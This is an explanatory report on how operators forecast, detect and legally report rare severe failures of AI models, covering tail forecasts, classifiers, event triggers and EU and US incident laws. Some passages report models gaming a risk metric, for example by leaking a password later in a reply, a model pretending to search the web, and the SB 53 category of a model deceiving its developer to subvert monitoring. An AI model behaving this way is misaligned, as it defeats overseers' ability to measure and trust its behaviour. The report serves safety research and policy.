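The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level. At a level of 10%, the line puts this share at about 1 dose question in 51,000.

The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* queries once. If all the other dose questions follow the same line, their average elicitation probability is about 0.007%. The assistant would then give about seven fatal answers in 100 days, and the aggregate risk would be 99.9%, even though no single question is likely to fail more than 13% of the time.

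Seven fatal answers in 100 days is about one in 15 million requests. At that rate, the test on the average error rate would need about 70,000 years of traffic to detect them. The forecast needs about ten million sampled answers, and something has to judge whether each one is dangerous. Sampling and judging that many answers is expensive, but a developer could do it before release.

### How accurate the forecasts were

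Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for 19 kinds of dangerous information, with up to 100,000 queries for each. For four Claude models, they made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could read directly from the model's word probabilities.

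Their baseline fitted a log-normal distribution to all the evaluation queries, so it extrapolated from typical queries as well as the riskiest ones. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
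| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line also underestimated the worst-query risk less often than the baseline did, 34% of the time compared with 72%.

When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tested, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

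A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to what an operator would want to know. The researchers sampled up to 500 answers per query and checked each for a key piece of dangerous information. The forecasts' average error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in use would be no worse than the worst in testing. When no test query elicited the information more than half the time but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. However, the elicitation probabilities were fairly high, which leaves less room for errors of several orders of magnitude.

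### When the line misleads

The forecast assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use, and that the shape of the tail can be estimated from ten scores. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examined what happens when these assumptions do not hold.

The forecast error has several sources. Fitting a line to a few points adds noise, which tends to make forecasts too high when there are only ten points. Error also arises because the true tail bends away from the line. The most dangerous error occurs when the test set happens to lack a rare kind of query.

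For example, suppose one dose question in 10,000 mentions an unusual combination of drugs, and the assistant gives a fatal answer to half of these questions. A test set of 999 questions has a 90% chance of containing none of them. In that case, the ten highest scores would all come from ordinary questions, and the line could fit them perfectly. In 100 days, the assistant would receive about ten questions about the combination and give about five fatal answers that the forecast had left out.

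Schwarzer and Niekum also found underestimates in real data. They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. In a separate analysis of five WildChat scores, including answer length and toxicity, forecasts were too high on average for four of them. An operator therefore can't correct the method by adding the same margin every time.

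Checking that the test questions resemble live traffic may not help either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by common measures of overall difference and still have very different worst cases. A drift detector that compares whole distributions could therefore report no problem even when the forecast is badly wrong.

Their remedy is to train the model so that its risk scores follow a line more closely. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. To test for this, they checked longer replies from some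 of the trained models and found no leaks.

The method also requires someone to define the behaviour first. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that measuring one fixed answer misses other answers that convey the same information. OpenAI could not have used the method to forecast GPT-4o's sycophancy without first adding a test for sycophancy.

The probability of a harmful answer also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to break the target models' safeguards. Rewording one request to the model Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The first figure is too small to check by sampling, but changes of several orders of magnitude were common. An operator who tests one phrasing of each dangerous question may therefore learn little about how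 the model will answer other phrasings.

### Cheaper estimates of rare behaviour

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then sample from the copy and weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the copy's. If the copy gives a certain answer one time in 10 and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a failure.

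This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original model. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. But it requires access to the model's weights, which a company renting a model from another developer usually lacks.

They also predicted the worst-query risk for new queries and found the predictions reliable. This supports forecasting from elicitation probabilities. It also improves on the fixed answers that Jones and colleagues mostly used, because a separate model judged whether each answer was harmful. But it was an easy test of extrapolation. The researchers randomly split 7,725 rewordings, using 30% for evaluation and 70% as the imagined deployment. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and almost every request in it also appeared in the evaluation set in different words.

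An altered model may also fail in different ways from the original. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a method that mixes a model with an unsafe version of it and extrapolates back to the original. One objection uses the example of a model that rarely insults people. If the original uses one word in its insults and the unsafe version uses another, mixing in more of the unsafe version makes only the second word more common. The extrapolation could then give a falsely low rate of one in a million.

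Other methods sample in stages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts sampling towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts that produce increasingly severe behaviour. If one in ten of the remaining prompts passes each of six stages, the final behaviour has a probability of one in a million, which researchers can estimate without waiting for it to occur by chance.

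Eshra and colleagues' method needs only the model's answers, in some cases as few as 200. They measured excessively long and repetitive answers, which cost money but seldom cause injury. Because the prompts came from an artificial distribution, they say their probabilities are suitable for comparing models but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

All these methods need to find some failures, or at least queries that come close to causing one. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that this is a serious limitation, because nobody can search every possible input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes an alternative, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the output. This can give an estimate even when no known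 input triggers the failure, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the distribution fits.

### Simulating a release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI estimates some failure rates without extrapolating. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next answer, and had another model grade the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared these predicted rates with the rates after release.

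OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of behaviour rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

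OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The assistant's original fault, at 1 in 100,000 requests, is just above this limit, so the method could measure it if the operator already had a test for fatal doses. Without such a test, the fault could go unnoticed, because Williams and colleagues put the detectable rate for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

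### Release gates and live triggers

A forecast could serve as a release gate, which blocks a new version if its predicted risk exceeds a limit. Suppose the operator will accept no more than one expected fatal answer in the 100 days before the next release. The forecast in the worked example is seven, so the gate would block the update. The same update would almost certainly pass a canary of 5,000 requests, because only about five of them would be dose questions.

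Choosing the limit is difficult. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of aggregate risk were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. If the assistant's forecast were off by as much, a forecast of 0.5 fatal answers could mean that ten would occur. To allow for this, the operator could require a forecast of 0.05 or less, but that would also block many versions that were safe enough. None of these studies measures how often such a limit would block a safe model or allow the release of a dangerous one. OpenAI has used its simulations to inform deployment decisions, but they estimate the rates of behaviours common enough to appear in a sample.

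Jones and colleagues also suggest using the highest elicitation probability as a live metric, and forecasting how much longer a model can stay in use at low risk. Each day, the operator could sample new questions, ask a separate copy of the assistant each one many times, and refit the line. An alert would fire when the forecast for the next month exceeded a limit. Unlike detectors that scan live traffic for failures, this alert could fire before anyone received a fatal answer. It would also reflect changes in what people ask, which a test set built before release cannot do.

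The researchers did not test this idea. A working trigger would have to adjust for the number of questions sampled, because the highest value in a larger sample tends to be higher even if the model hasn't changed. It would also have to guard against the false alarms that come from repeating a test every day.

The evidence for long extrapolations is limited too. Jones and colleagues expect their method to work for billions of queries, but they tested it only on deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the evaluation set, because checking larger ones would have cost too much. They also left for later work the question of how well the method handles changes in the kinds of queries, such as when attackers adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models that do not reason before replying, so their results may not carry over to long conversations or to agents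 that take hundreds of actions.

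## Do triggers on single severe events work better?

An event trigger fires on one confirmed case of a named kind of failure, regardless of the average error rate. For example, the assistant's operator might decide that engineers must respond the same day whenever the assistant recommends a fatal dose. Finding ten dangerous answers among a million is still difficult, but a good classifier can help reviewers find one within a day, while a test on the average error rate takes 3.3 years.

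### From detection to response

The operator lists the kinds of severe event to look for, such as fatal medical advice. Software searches all traffic for them, and users and staff can report cases it misses. A person reads each suspected case and confirms or dismisses it. The operator then grades confirmed cases by severity, which determines the response.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar process for finding ChatGPT users who may be planning violence. Classifiers and other automated systems flag conversations or accounts, and trained staff read them in context. The staff can dismiss a case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, where staff rate the risk using structured criteria. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, it tells the police. An operator could follow the same steps to find dangerous answers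 instead of dangerous users.

The process can fail even when detection works. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account belonging to the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Staff reviewed the account and the company banned it, but OpenAI did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, writes in a letter to a Canadian minister that the company has since made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the same account to the police. The attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public.

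Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new criteria are about right. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

Operators also have to write their own severity grades. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that the AI industry has no standard way to classify incidents. For example, the assistant's operator might block all answers about doses within minutes if a patient received fatal advice, but wait until the next working day if the dose appeared in a short story.

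A single confirmed case shows that the assistant can fail in this way, but not how often it does. Engineers would next search stored conversations for similar answers and find the version that first gave them, to learn whether a rollback could help.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a classifier checks all of the assistant's answers. It catches 90% of the fatal recommendations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other answers. Each day it produces:

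- true flags: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false flags: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Harmless answers outnumber fatal ones by 100,000 to one, so only about one flag in 112 is correct, even though the classifier clears 99.9% of harmless answers.

Reading the flags is still worthwhile. At one minute each, they take about 17 hours a day, which is work for two or three people. If the reviewers instead read 1,000 randomly chosen answers a day, they would find a fatal one every 100 days on average, and in that time the assistant would give about 1,000 people fatal advice.

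A slower, more careful model could check the flags before people do. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones.

| What reviewers read | Answers a day | Fatal recommendations among them |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,000 | 1 every 100 days |
| Classifier's flags | 1,009 | 9 a day |
| Flags that pass the second check | 58 | 8 a day |

This cuts the reading by more than 90% and misses about one true case a day. The reduction would be smaller if both models made the same mistakes.

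The ratio of false flags to true ones rises as failures become rarer. If the assistant gave fatal advice only once every ten days, reviewers would read about 11,000 false flags for each true one. A reviewer who has dismissed thousands of flags in a row may well dismiss the true one too.

The 90% figure is also an average, so the classifier might catch every failure in English and none in a less common language. A fault confined to that language could then continue indefinitely without setting off the trigger. If the misses were random, the classifier would almost certainly catch at least one of the ten failures each day.

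### How live classifiers and reviewers have performed

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is an audit of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Four of its six authors work for the company, but the paper gives unusually detailed figures. Ash has two layers of protection against suicide and self-harm. The chatbot is trained to offer crisis helplines, and a separate classifier scans users' messages and displays a banner with the same kind of help. The classifier uses a fast model that flags messages liberally and a slower one that checks those flags.

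The researchers took 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, and had another language model judge each one four times. Clinicians read the conversations that this judge flagged but Ash's classifier had not.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's votes needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Those that Ash's classifier had also caught | 300 | 156 |
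| Conversations clinicians read | 276 | 68 |
| Genuine risk of suicide or self-harm | 45 (16%) | 35 (51%) |
| Genuine risk, but Ash offered no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 genuine cases, or at least 15% of those the judge found. In 77 of the 80, the chatbot offered crisis resources anyway, which supports having two layers. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts. The classifier missed later messages in this code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly.

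The researchers required more votes in December because September had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing. The change cut the amount of reading by three quarters. It would still have caught all three of September's failures, since each had at least three votes.

Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the judge's or the classifier's results. Six involved genuine risk, and the judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless ones. With only six cases, the judge's true detection rate could be as low as 54%. Ash offered help in all six, but by the rule of three, the rate of conversations with an unmet risk could still be as high as 0.5%. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of this size could fail to include rare kinds of miss.

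More than half of the judge's flags in the random sample were correct because genuine risk was relatively common there, at one conversation in 100. The assistant's fault is 1,000 times rarer. The judge wrongly flagged 0.84% of harmless conversations. At that rate, it would produce about 8,400 false flags a day on the assistant's traffic and at most ten true ones.

The gaming company Roblox searches for a single kind of severe event on a much larger scale. Its system, Sentinel, scans about 6 billion chat messages a day for signs that an adult is grooming a child, and scores each message by comparing it with examples of harmless and harmful chat. Averaging a user's scores could bury a few dangerous messages among many friendly ones, so Sentinel measures skewness, which is high when a few extreme scores stretch the distribution to one side (Roblox, 2025).

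Trained analysts review the users that Sentinel flags. In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox send about 1,200 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and it accounted for 35% of the cases that Roblox detected. Roblox does not give a false alarm rate, but InfoQ (2025) notes that Sentinel favours recall over precision, so experts have to screen every suspicious case.

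Newer classifiers make it easier to limit flags to the number reviewers can handle. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) presents one that gives each message a continuous score, so an operator can reduce flags gradually by raising the threshold. Models that write out a verdict tend to produce scores near 0 or 1, so raising their threshold discards many real violations. The paper's classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 89% on its developers' own benchmark.

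A benchmark score like this does not carry over to rare events. A classifier with 90% precision and 90% recall on a test set that is half violations wrongly flags 10% of the harmless items. At that rate, it would produce 100,000 false flags a day for the assistant. To avoid this, the operator would need a much stricter threshold, which would make the classifier miss more fatal recommendations.

### Severity-weighted averages

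An operator could keep the average but give severe failures more weight. The assistant normally makes 20,000 mild errors in a million answers, so its mean loss is 0.02 per answer. If each fatal recommendation counts as 1,000 mild errors, ten of them add 10,000 and raise the mean loss to 0.03. An alert at 0.025 would fire on about 95% of days.

The result depends heavily on the weight. If a fatal recommendation counted as 100 errors, ten of them would raise the mean loss only to 0.021 and the alert would not fire. The method also needs the same classifier and reviewers as an event trigger. If the operator relied on a random sample of 10,000 answers instead, the sample would contain no fatal recommendations on about 90% of days, and the estimated mean loss would stay near 0.02. On most other days it would contain one, and the estimate would jump to about 0.12.

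A weighted average is most useful when severe failures happen several times a day and the operator wants to combine them with milder ones. Suppose the assistant gives fatal advice once every ten days. With a weight of 1,000, a fatal answer raises that day's loss from about 20,000 to 21,000, which is too little to trigger the alert at 25,000. Random variation in mild errors is only about 140 a day, so the operator could safely lower the alert to 20,500. The alert would then fire on almost exactly the days with a fatal answer, so the operator might as well use an event trigger.

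### Conditional value at risk

Tail measures summarise only the worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk, which comes from finance, is the average loss in the worst cases, often the worst 5%.

The worst 5% of the assistant's answers in a day is 50,000 answers. These normally include all 20,000 mild errors, so their average loss is 0.4. Ten fatal recommendations, each with a weight of 1,000, raise it to 0.6, the same 50% rise as in the ordinary weighted mean. A 5% tail is too wide to isolate the fatal answers. In the worst 100 answers, the average loss would rise from 1 to about 101, but to identify those 100, the operator has to score the severity of all million answers accurately.

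Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used this measure to compare 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, with three language models as judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average risk score was slightly lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's (0.45 compared with 0.46), but its average on its worst 5% of prompts was higher (3.78 compared with 3.50).

Abhishek and colleagues' overall results for the 11 models only weakly support their conclusion that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Ranking the models by the tail instead of the mean swaps only the two models above, and any two models that differ twofold in the tail also differ almost threefold or more in the mean. The tail measure might add more where severe failures are rare, but these prompts were chosen to be difficult.

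### Charts of the time between events

Some severe events will recur despite an operator's best efforts, and the operator needs to know whether they are becoming more frequent. Factories and mines have long had this problem. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) notes that conventional control charts may be inadequate for rare but critical events, so engineers chart the time between events instead. According to *Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (2019), such a chart can respond as soon as an event happens, while a daily or monthly count isn't complete until the period ends.

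Suppose reviewers have confirmed a severe failure about once every 100 days, at random times. The probability that the next one follows within *t* days is:

1 − e^(−*t*/100)

This is 5% when *t* is about 5.1 days. If the chart fires whenever two failures occur less than 5.1 days apart, it gives a false alarm after one failure in 20, or about once every five and a half years. If an update makes the failure happen daily, the chart will usually fire at the second failure, about two days after the update. If the failure becomes only ten times as common, the chart fires after three or four failures, which takes about five weeks.

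A related kind of chart also tracks how severe each event is. *Non-Parametric Time Between Events and Amplitude Methods for Monitoring Drought Characteristics* (2025) traces the approach to a 2009 chart that plots each event's magnitude divided by the time since the previous event. An operator could use the number of people harmed as the magnitude.

For fatal advice, an event trigger is better because it fires at the first confirmed case. Charts suit events that do not each justify an emergency response, such as near misses in which a filter blocked a fatal dose before the user saw it. Sidhu and colleagues find that mature high-risk industries systematically track near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The operator would have to interpret a near-miss chart carefully, because a better classifier also shortens the time between confirmed events.

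### Alert fatigue

Engineers who received 1,000 false flags a day would probably start to ignore them, as Google warns. The flags should therefore go to reviewers, and engineers should receive an alert only when a reviewer confirms a case. Sidhu and colleagues recommend ranking alerts and merging duplicates, but never letting software suppress alerts in the most severe categories.

False alarms do more harm when the response targets a person. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes software that scans what American pupils write. In Lawrence, Kansas, a program called Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds nonissues. More than 200 alerts came from homework. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke that the software had picked up, and her mother says she was strip-searched and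 spent the night in a cell. Officials say the software has also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, but Newsday reports that no independent study has shown that it measurably reduces either.

An operator who only wants to fix a model can tolerate many more false alarms, because a mistaken flag about the assistant takes a reviewer a minute to check and leads to no action against the user.

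When companies pass on flags without checking them, the recipients have to do the checking. The US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises the National Center's complaints about reports it received in 2025. The complaints included that TikTok routinely reported material unrelated to child exploitation, and that police could not act on more than 80% of the Snapchat reports on which they gave feedback. According to the committee, Roblox later changed its reporting threshold to reduce such reports, and the National Center wrote that all the companies criticised had significantly improved their reports.

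### Privacy

Reviewers cannot confirm an event without reading the conversation, and privacy protections can limit their access. Newsday points out that Roblox can scan private chats because it does not encrypt them. The Ash audit covered only users who had agreed to share their data, and they may differ from other users. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its search for the bugs in Claude.

In an extreme case, Amazon's AI services sent the National Center more than 1.1 million reports of suspected child exploitation in 2025, and police could act on none of them because Amazon kept too little information. A representative said Amazon had deliberately designed its systems not to keep the content or information about the user.

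Targeted review would expose about 0.1% of the assistant's conversations to reviewers, no more than the random sample of 1,000 would. But the classifier would mostly select people asking about medicines, illness or overdoses, who may have the strongest reasons to want privacy. Operators can reduce the intrusion by removing names before review, limiting who has access and deleting dismissed cases quickly. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that keeping less data makes it harder to reconstruct how a failure happened.

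### Events that nobody named

An event trigger cannot fire on a kind of failure nobody has thought to look for. OpenAI had no sycophancy test when it released the GPT-4o update, so it would probably have had no event trigger for sycophancy either. Broad categories help, since "advice that could kill someone who follows it" covers more than "fatal doses of painkillers", but the broader category is harder for a classifier to recognise and for reviewers to agree on.

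User reports are the main protection against this problem. The National Center told the Senate that Roblox submitted very few reports of sadistic exploitation, in which groups push children into harming themselves, compared with the public. Yet Sidhu and colleagues found that only six of 11 AI developers' published safety frameworks explicitly described channels for reporting problems. User reports can also miss fatal failures, because a person who trusts a dangerous answer may die before reporting it.

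Reading random answers can reveal unnamed failures if they are fairly common. If the assistant's reviewers read 200 random answers a day, they would see a failure that affects one answer in 1,000 about every five days, and might recognise it as a new kind of harm. If the failure affected one answer in 100,000, they would wait 500 days on average to see it.

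## How do current laws define a reportable AI incident?

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require certain AI incidents to be reported to a government, though the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until 1 January 2027. All of them define a reportable incident by the harm it causes or by naming a kind of event, much as an event trigger does. None requires a report just because a metric has crossed a set value.

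### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
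- serious harm to property or the environment

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The provider is the company that offers the system under its own name. Many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification are high-risk.

The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a serious incident that also harms people's collective interests across several EU countries. A provider that is still missing facts can send an incomplete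 report first. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, failing to report can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These limits start when the operator learns of the incident, so they do not shorten the detection delay. If the operator learned of a death after the 173 days that a cumulative-sum chart might take to detect it, the 10-day reporting limit would start only then.

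Article 73 also affects rollback and retraining. After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it and take corrective action. But during the investigation, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. An automatic rollback or retrain could make such a change before anyone knew about the incident. It is unclear whether this would break the rule, because the rule concerns changes made during an investigation. An operator can avoid most of the problem by keeping old versions of the model with their data and logs.

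Many health chatbots would fall largely outside this duty. If a high-risk system is itself a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches, because EU medical device law has its own reporting rules for deaths and injuries.

Article 73 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. That postponement could also delay the reporting duty in practice.

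### A drop in accuracy as a malfunction

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains how the Commission would interpret these terms. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the Commission held a consultation on the draft from 26 September to 7 November 2025, starting almost two months after the Act's deadline for issuing the guidance. The draft is not binding, and the Commission can change the wording in a final version.

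The draft gives four examples of an incident or malfunction: a misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. It also counts a system as malfunctioning if it performs worse than described in the provider's technical documentation. A threshold trigger could therefore detect a malfunction in the legal sense, but the Act requires a report only if the malfunction leads to one of the listed harms.

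Suppose the assistant were a high-risk system and its documentation stated that 98% of its answers would be correct. A rise in its error rate from 2% to 5% would be a malfunction, but the operator would not have to report it if all the errors were mild. The operator would have to report a single wrong answer that caused a death, even if the error rate stayed at 2%. Under the draft, even one misclassification can be an incident, so the operator could not easily excuse the death by pointing to the system's low overall error rate.

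The draft interprets causation fairly broadly. An incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it, even if another person's decision came in between. For example, if an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor therefore makes the wrong diagnosis, the resulting harm to the patient counts. However, the draft excludes incidents that result from unexpected user errors. An operator might argue that a user who took a fatal dose had ignored a warning, and the authorities would have to decide whether the operator should have foreseen this misuse.

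Serious harm to health can include a temporary impairment of a bodily function or an illness that puts someone in hospital. For property, the draft suggests that the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. This threshold applies to the harm, whereas the operator's 2.5% alert applies to the system's performance.

Error rates matter most for infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft would require providers to report these only if they significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, such as when a biometric system frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. A single mistake would not show this pattern, so comparing error rates between groups could provide the best evidence. But the draft doesn't set a ratio or difference at which a provider must report, and a disparity would be reportable only if it infringed EU law.

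### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Article 73 does not cover the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Act calls the most capable of these models with systemic risk. Article 55(1)(c) requires their providers to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Providers must report "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, but Article 55 sets no deadline in days.

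The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) supplies the numbers. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to send an initial report within these limits:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
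| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to the harm is enough to make an incident reportable. The time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement, which may be long after the harm.

The code does more than Article 73 to help companies become aware of incidents. It requires them to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to make reporting easier for users and others. This is sensible, because complaints first revealed many of the failures at Anthropic and OpenAI.

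Companies must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause and include any related patterns the company found while monitoring the model, such as aggregate data on near misses. This is the closest the code comes to requiring companies to report a metric, and it applies only after a serious incident.

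A near miss does not require a report by itself, because no listed harm has occurred. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the code uses near misses elsewhere. For example, a company must reassess its safety framework if the company itself judges that near misses suggest the systemic risks from its models are no longer acceptable.

The code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3(49) does not list such breaches as a harm, and the code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions. It is therefore unclear whether a serious incident has occurred if a model breaks into another company's systems without doing serious damage.

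### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws apply to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". This can be any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
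- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model evading the control of its developer or user, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

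Deception is the only item on the list that does not require harm. Deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it is not reportable.

Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) says that New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law define a critical safety incident identically. The start of the definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* matches California's, and the full definition in a May 2026 General Assembly amendment also matches California's. The Illinois governor signed the law on 6 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

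The states differ more in their deadlines and in who receives the reports. New York developers must report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to KPMG. New York's governor announced a 72-hour limit when signing the original act in December 2025.

| State | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Since 1 January 2026 |
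| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, as announced in 2025 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Illinois, the General Assembly's amendment started the 72-hour deadline once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. As in the EU, a developer that has not noticed an incident does not have to report it.

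Illinois can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and New York's penalties have a similar structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

These definitions are far narrower than the EU's. Suppose that 60 people died over a year after following advice about doses from the assistant, which ran on a frontier model. Nobody had stolen the model's weights, and it had not helped to make a weapon, escaped anyone's control or deceived its developer. The deaths happened separately, so they would probably not count as a single incident. The developer would probably not have to report any of them under the three state laws, while just one of them could be enough to require a report in the EU.

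SB 53 uses the word "threshold" for a model's capabilities, not for reportable incidents. Large developers must publish how they define and assess the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, for example whether it could give expert help with a biological weapon. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer's published framework determines what precautions follow, but crossing it is not a critical safety incident.

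The reports can be very short. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The public cannot obtain the reports through California's public records law, although the state must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. A regulator would have to ask for more information to learn how often a model failed or how its error rate had changed.

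### The Hugging Face breach

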